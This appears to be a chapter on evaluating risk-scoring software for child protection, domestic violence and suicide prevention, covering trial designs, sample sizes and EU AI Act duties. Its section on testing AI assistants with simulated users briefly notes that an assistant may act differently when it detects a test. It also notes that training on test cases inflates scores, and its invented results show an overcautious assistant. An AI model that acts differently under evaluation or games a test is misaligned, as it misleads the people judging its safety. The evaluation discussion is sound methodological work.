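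Even a silent run can cause public outrage. In November 2014 officials sent Anne Tolley, New Zealand's new social development minister, a plan to test a model that predicted child maltreatment. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* describes the study, which would have scored every child born in 2015. RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) puts the number of children at 60,000. After two years, officials would have checked whether the children with high scores had more recorded maltreatment.

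Tolley thought the officials meant to withhold help from children in danger to see whether the predictions came true. *Governing by Algorithm* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2021) reports that she wrote "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" on the proposal and ordered officials to stop immediately. She also had the document released with her notes on it, which caused a media outcry in 2015.

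The officials had not intended to withhold any services. The ministry said police and child protection staff would have responded to reports as usual. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model, said the children would have received exactly the same services without the study. The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, doubted that any ethics committee would approve the study, but he too understood it to mean not intervening when risks were high.

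Dare was right that the study would have taken nothing away from the children. But once officials have a list of the babies they believe are in most danger, they have to choose whether to act on it. If a baby on the list died, they would have to explain why nobody had visited. The defence for not visiting is that the list was untested, and that sending people to thousands of homes because of it could also do harm.

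Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by waiting until the two years are over and then calculating the scores from the records as they stood at birth. This tests accuracy without giving anyone a list of babies in supposed danger. The ministry turned to a similar approach, using anonymised past cases. If an agency needs a live run to check its data supply, it can keep the scores sealed until the end. It should also agree beforehand that anyone who comes across direct evidence of danger, such as a recorded injury, must report it.

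Tolley also saw no clear path from a score to useful help, and asked whether officials would knock on a family's door and announce that it had "a propensity for violence". McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* reports that Nevil Pierse, a statistician who reviewed the study, wanted the whole project stopped and thought it did nothing about the causes of abuse. Both were asking what would happen after the flag, which two years of silent scoring would not have shown.

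### Designs that measure the effect of acting

To measure reactions, an agency has to act in some cases and not in others, and know why each person ended up in their group.

The Colorado child protection trial randomised whether staff could see the score. This design measures the effect of giving staff the software, including whatever they do with it, so it suits an agency deciding whether to buy the software. It assumes that cases in one group don't affect the other. A worker who sees scores on Monday may judge Tuesday's unscored cases differently, which would hide part of the effect. The design also provides little evidence about the effects of visits or removals if the scores seldom change what staff do.

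An agency can test the action itself by randomising it among borderline cases. Two workers read each file separately and decide whether they would visit. The agency follows their decision if they agree, and a computer decides at random if they don't. Nobody loses a visit that both workers thought necessary, which makes the design easier to defend. Staff must follow the computer's choice. They must also be unable to predict it, because they might otherwise change their judgement to get the result they want. If the two workers disagree about 10 percent of 5,000 cases, the trial has 500 people. Its result applies only to cases like theirs.

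When a score triggers an action at a fixed cut-off, the agency can compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Suppose 70 percent of those just above get a visit and 12 percent are harmed, while 30 percent of those just below get a visit and 10 percent are harmed. The cut-off then led to 40 more visits and two more people harmed per 100. Dividing two by 40 shows that a visit raised the risk of harm by 5 percentage points for people who got one only because of the cut-off. This assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that nobody can push a case over it. An officer filling in a questionnaire might tick one more box for a woman he is worried about. An unusually large number of cases just above the cut-off would suggest this is happening.

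The Allegheny County hospital study and the West Midlands arrest study compared cases according to which doctor or police team happened to get them. An agency can do the same with its existing records if those studies' assumptions hold, most importantly that cases reach staff more or less by chance. Later studies would be much stronger if the agency assigned cases by strict rota and recorded who made each decision.

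Finally, an agency can introduce the software in a few areas at a time, in random order. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and the alcohol volunteers' trial used it. Every area gets the software eventually, which makes the plan easier for local managers to accept. But more areas have the software in later months, so a general rise in violence could look like an effect of the software. The analysis has to separate the software's effect from the general trend, and it can mislead if people in an area change their behaviour before the software arrives.

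Staggered introduction of the software across towns can detect whether flagging keeps women away from clinics, a harm that the other designs usually miss. If word spreads that a clinic's flags lead to police visits, women may be too frightened to attend, whichever trial group they would have been in. Comparing patients within that clinic would then show no difference, but comparing whole towns with and without the software could reveal the drop in attendance.

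### An offer of help that was followed by more self-harm

A large American trial shows the value of comparing offers of help with usual care. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of helping outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Software at four health systems identified these patients from medical records. The researchers randomly assigned 18,882 of them to an offer of one of the two kinds of help or to usual care alone.

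One group was offered care management, in which staff regularly checked patients' risk and helped them get treatment. Another was offered online training in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. A coach sent this group encouraging messages. Both programmes ran mostly through online messages for up to a year, on top of normal care.

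| Group | Patients analysed | Patients with a self-harm event within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 |
| Offer of care management | 6,230 | 172 |
| Offer of skills training | 6,227 | 206 |

Care management made no clear difference. Patients offered training harmed themselves at a rate 29 percent higher than those in usual care (97.5 percent confidence interval 2 to 64 percent). That is about seven more people for every 1,000 offered training. The interval barely excludes zero, so the true increase could be very small.

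Without the usual-care group, the harm would probably have gone unnoticed. The published self-harm rate was 3.92 percent in the training group and 3.27 percent in usual care. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected a rate of about 3.75 percent, so the training group's rate would have looked unremarkable on its own.

The increase might partly reflect better recording. Patients in touch with a coach might be readier to see a doctor after hurting themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) describes two checks for this. One counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, when patients have less choice about getting care. By this measure, the training group's rate was 34 percent higher. The other added injuries and poisonings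 that doctors had not originally recorded as self-harm, and the difference fell to 17 percent. Neither result was statistically significant. That drop could mean that recording explains some of the gap, or that the added injuries included ordinary accidents. The result for severe cases makes it harder to believe that recording explains the whole gap.

The researchers found that risk was higher among people who engaged only briefly. To explain this, they suggested that some patients may have been dissatisfied and "become more discouraged", as quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. About 39 percent of patients tried the training, but only 2 percent were still using it after nine months. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because patients may also have dropped out when they were already getting worse.

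Simon and Shortreed also ask whether they had skipped a step. Earlier trials had given a much fuller treatment to a few hundred motivated volunteers, while theirs offered a pared-down version to thousands of people who had not asked for it. This difference could easily explain why the training didn't help, but not why more people came to harm.

The flag itself may have been sound, even though the particular help that followed it failed. Simon's team wrote that the findings don't argue against systematic efforts to identify people at risk, according to Psychiatric News (2022).

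Because of how the trial handled consent, it could count everyone the software had flagged. According to its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the researchers assigned patients to groups before asking anything of them and never contacted those in usual care. Patients who got an offer learned that it was part of a study and could refuse. Asking everyone first would have respected patients' choice more fully, but the trial would then have missed people who ignore such messages, and a health system would message those people too.

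### How many people a test needs

Even this trial recorded only 45 deaths from self-harm across all three groups. The worst outcomes are usually rare, and rare outcomes require enormous trials. If a and b are the shares of people harmed in two equal groups, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The figure 7.85 comes from the common choice of an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the trial's "power") and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a trial to detect half the difference must be about four times as large.

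| Outcome | Without the action | With it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.03% | 0.06% | 78,500 |
| Repeat assault | 14% | 17% | 2,300 |
| Repeat assault, if the score changes the action in only one case in five | 14% | 14.6% | 53,400 |

The top row starts from the rate of killings among Spanish women who report abuse. To find out whether an action had doubled that rate, researchers would need 157,000 women, far more than the 107,000 active cases in VioGén. If it had, they would expect about 24 killings in one group and 47 in the other.

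A trial with 2,300 women per group could detect the rise in assaults but would provide almost no evidence about killings. If no woman in the group with the action died, the highest plausible death rate would be about 0.13 percent, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of people in the group. The action could make killings four times as common without any occurring in the trial, so an absence of deaths would be very weak evidence of safety.

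The bottom row shows why it can be hard to detect harm by randomising access to a score. If staff would have done the same thing in four cases out of five anyway, any effect has to come from the remaining fifth, so the trial needs more people to detect it. Trials that compare towns or offices usually need even more, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes.

Agencies running small trials can measure the same outcomes in the same way, so that researchers can combine the results. They can also count serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. But an injury count would have missed most of the additional deaths after arrests in Milwaukee, which came from illness.

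### Finding harm that nobody reports

Police reports of assault are cheap to collect and fairly common, but an intervention can change how often people report. Suppose 170 of 1,000 women suffer another assault if the police stay away, and half of them report it, giving 85 reports. If police visits raise the number assaulted to 200 but frighten women into reporting less, so that only 35 percent report it, the police receive 70 reports. Reports have then fallen by 18 percent even though assaults have risen by 18 percent.

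The error can also make a programme look more harmful than it is. A woman with a good support worker may report attacks she would once have kept to herself, and the programme that gave her the confidence to report them will appear to have caused more violence.

| Source | Why it helps | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | A badly injured woman may need treatment even if she won't call the police | Her partner may stop her from going, or she may say she fell |
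| Death records | Almost every death appears in them | Deaths are rare, and may come years later |
| Confidential interviews | They can reveal threats and control that leave no injury | The women in most danger may be the hardest to reach |

Interviewers have to contact both groups in the same way and at the same times. They can use the housing officer's methods for safe contact, and garbling the answers, a method tested in Bangladesh, might make it safer for women to tell them about violence. If 80 percent of one group answers and only 60 percent of the other, the researchers should work out how the result would change if many of the women who didn't answer had suffered harm.

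Simon and Shortreed firmly rejected surveys as a way to check for missed self-harm in their trial. One likely reason is that the usual-care patients didn't know about the study, and the trial was supposed to leave them alone. Interviews are harder to do without when studying partner violence, because much of the harm never reaches a hospital. But a phone call can provoke a jealous man, so researchers should treat the interview as an intervention too.

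The agency needs more than one source of evidence. If police reports fall while hospital injuries rise, victims are probably reporting less of the violence. If both fall and women describe less fear in private, the agency has good reason to believe that the women are safer.

### Monitoring a system in use

The risk of harm remains after a successful trial because staff, software and abusers' behaviour change. An agency can keep comparing outcomes by randomising access to the score in, say, 5 percent of cases. It should also look at results for each group separately.

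The dark logic model can suggest which groups to check, such as women who live with the reported person or who could face deportation. The list should be short. If an agency runs independent checks on 20 groups and the action harms none of them, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference by luck. A surprising result in one group is a reason to collect more data, and to be careful with that group in the meantime.

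Iowa Now reports that Aislinn Conrad wants agencies to audit such systems for unfair results before using them and regularly afterwards, and to let families contest a flag. Successful challenges would also show the agency where the software goes wrong.

Staff need to write rules for stopping before they see any results, because once a programme has a budget and supporters, it is easy to find reasons to wait for more data. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Five checks at the usual 5 percent level carry about a 14 percent chance of one, so statisticians set a stricter level for each check. An agency may reasonably accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, because pausing a useful programme for a month usually does less damage than running a harmful one for a year. A pause should stop new actions without cancelling protection that people already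 rely on.

In the suicide prevention trial, an independent board reviewed safety three times a year. The ethics committee had ruled that these reviews must leave out patients who actively refused an offer, which biased the comparison with usual care. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would refuse an offer and have a 1 percent risk of self-harm, while the other 800 have a 4 percent risk. If the offer has no effect, 34 people in each group harm themselves. Leaving out the refusers raises the rate in the group with the offer from 3.4 to 4 percent. The usual-care rate stays at 3.4 percent, because no one in that group had the chance to refuse and the patients who would have can't be identified.

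Simon and Shortreed report that the figures crossed the warning threshold at the last review, so programmers added the patients who had refused. The figures fell back below the threshold, and the board let the trial continue. The final analysis found more self-harm after all. Deaths had taken time to reach the records, and staff checked patients' charts only at the end. Shortreed advises including everyone in safety reviews from the start.

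Reviews of individual cases can find causes that statistics miss. After a killing, reviewers can trace who learned of the flag and when, and may discover that a letter about a refuge went to the address the victim shared with her husband. They can't tell from one case how often this happens. Knowing that somebody died can also make a reasonable decision look foolish. To limit this bias, reviewers who don't yet know the outcome could read the file up to the day of the decision, mixed in with similar files of people who stayed safe, and say what they would have done.

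Finally, an agency needs to follow some of the people it didn't flag to learn whom the software missed. If 2 percent of 10,000 unflagged people come to harm, a random sample of 1,000 should include about 20 of them. The agency can compare those 20 with the people it flagged to look for a type of danger that the score doesn't measure. It should also check on people who stopped using the service, since some may have left because they feared being flagged.

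### Testing an assistant with simulated cases

Companies can test an AI assistant on invented users before any real person depends on it. The studies of advice on spyware graded answers to written questions, but much of the danger comes from facts the user never mentions. A better test uses pairs of cases that differ only in one hidden fact.

Suppose a simulated woman writes that she wants to leave her husband and asks for help making a plan. In one version he never touches her phone, and in the other he reads it every night. Her opening message is the same in both, and she mentions the phone only if the assistant asks. After the conversation, a second program plays the husband. It receives whatever would be visible on her phone that evening and follows fixed rules about what he notices and does.

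If the assistant writes the same detailed plan into the chat in both versions, it has failed to find out whether the phone is safe. A good assistant asks this early. If the phone isn't safe, the assistant suggests a helpline she can call from elsewhere and leaves the date and address out of the chat. The testers repeat each version many times because an assistant may ask in one conversation and not in the next.

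Invented results for two assistants show what the testers might learn from 100 runs of each version:

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Husband reads the phone: he discovers the plan | 60 | 15 |
| Husband doesn't read it: she gets a usable plan | 90 | 55 |

Y is safer when he reads the phone, but it is so cautious that nearly half of the women whose phones are safe leave without a usable plan. Testers who ran only the dangerous version would have missed this problem.

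The hidden fact may be that the parent who would get an alert is the one hurting the child, or that the person asking how to find a frightened woman is the husband she fled. If the assistant can contact others, the testers can compare what happens when it alerts the father, the mother or nobody.

These tests have serious limits. The simulated husband does what his designers expect, so the test can't show how often real men retaliate. A simulated victim may answer every question clearly, while a frightened person may lie, misunderstand or close the app. The assistant may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and a company that trains on the test cases will get good scores without making anyone safer. Simulation is best for rejecting bad designs with little effort. A design that passes still needs a careful trial with real users, starting with mild actions such as advice.

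### What European law requires

The European Union will make some checks on protective software compulsory. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses of AI, including tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. In its guidance, the European Commission calls software that rates the danger to domestic violence victims a "classic example". It also considers tools high-risk if criminal courts use them to estimate the chance of further partner violence when deciding on restraining orders. Software that predicts only where crime will happen falls outside this category.

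In migration, the list covers lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a person poses, tools that help officials examine asylum claims, and tools that identify people, except those that verify travel documents. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, software that judges whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible is high-risk, but software that only transcribes, translates or neutrally summarises an interview can be exempt. That exemption looks generous given the faulty summaries in the British pilot. Migration forecasts that identify nobody aren't high-risk either.

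The list has no separate entry for child protection screening, so the rules might not apply to a European version of the Allegheny tool unless another entry covered it, such as the one on eligibility for public services.

For high-risk tools, the Act requires developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents. A public authority must assign competent people to oversee the tool. Before first using it, the authority must assess who could be harmed and what it would do if that happened. A dark logic model would be a good basis for this assessment. But the Act doesn't require anyone to compare people who received the action with similar people who didn't, so an agency with an accurate tool could comply fully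 and never find out that its visits were making people less safe.

As of December 2026, agencies don't have to meet these requirements. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. If VioGén counts as AI under the Act, the Spanish police could keep using its present design until August 2030 without meeting the requirements.
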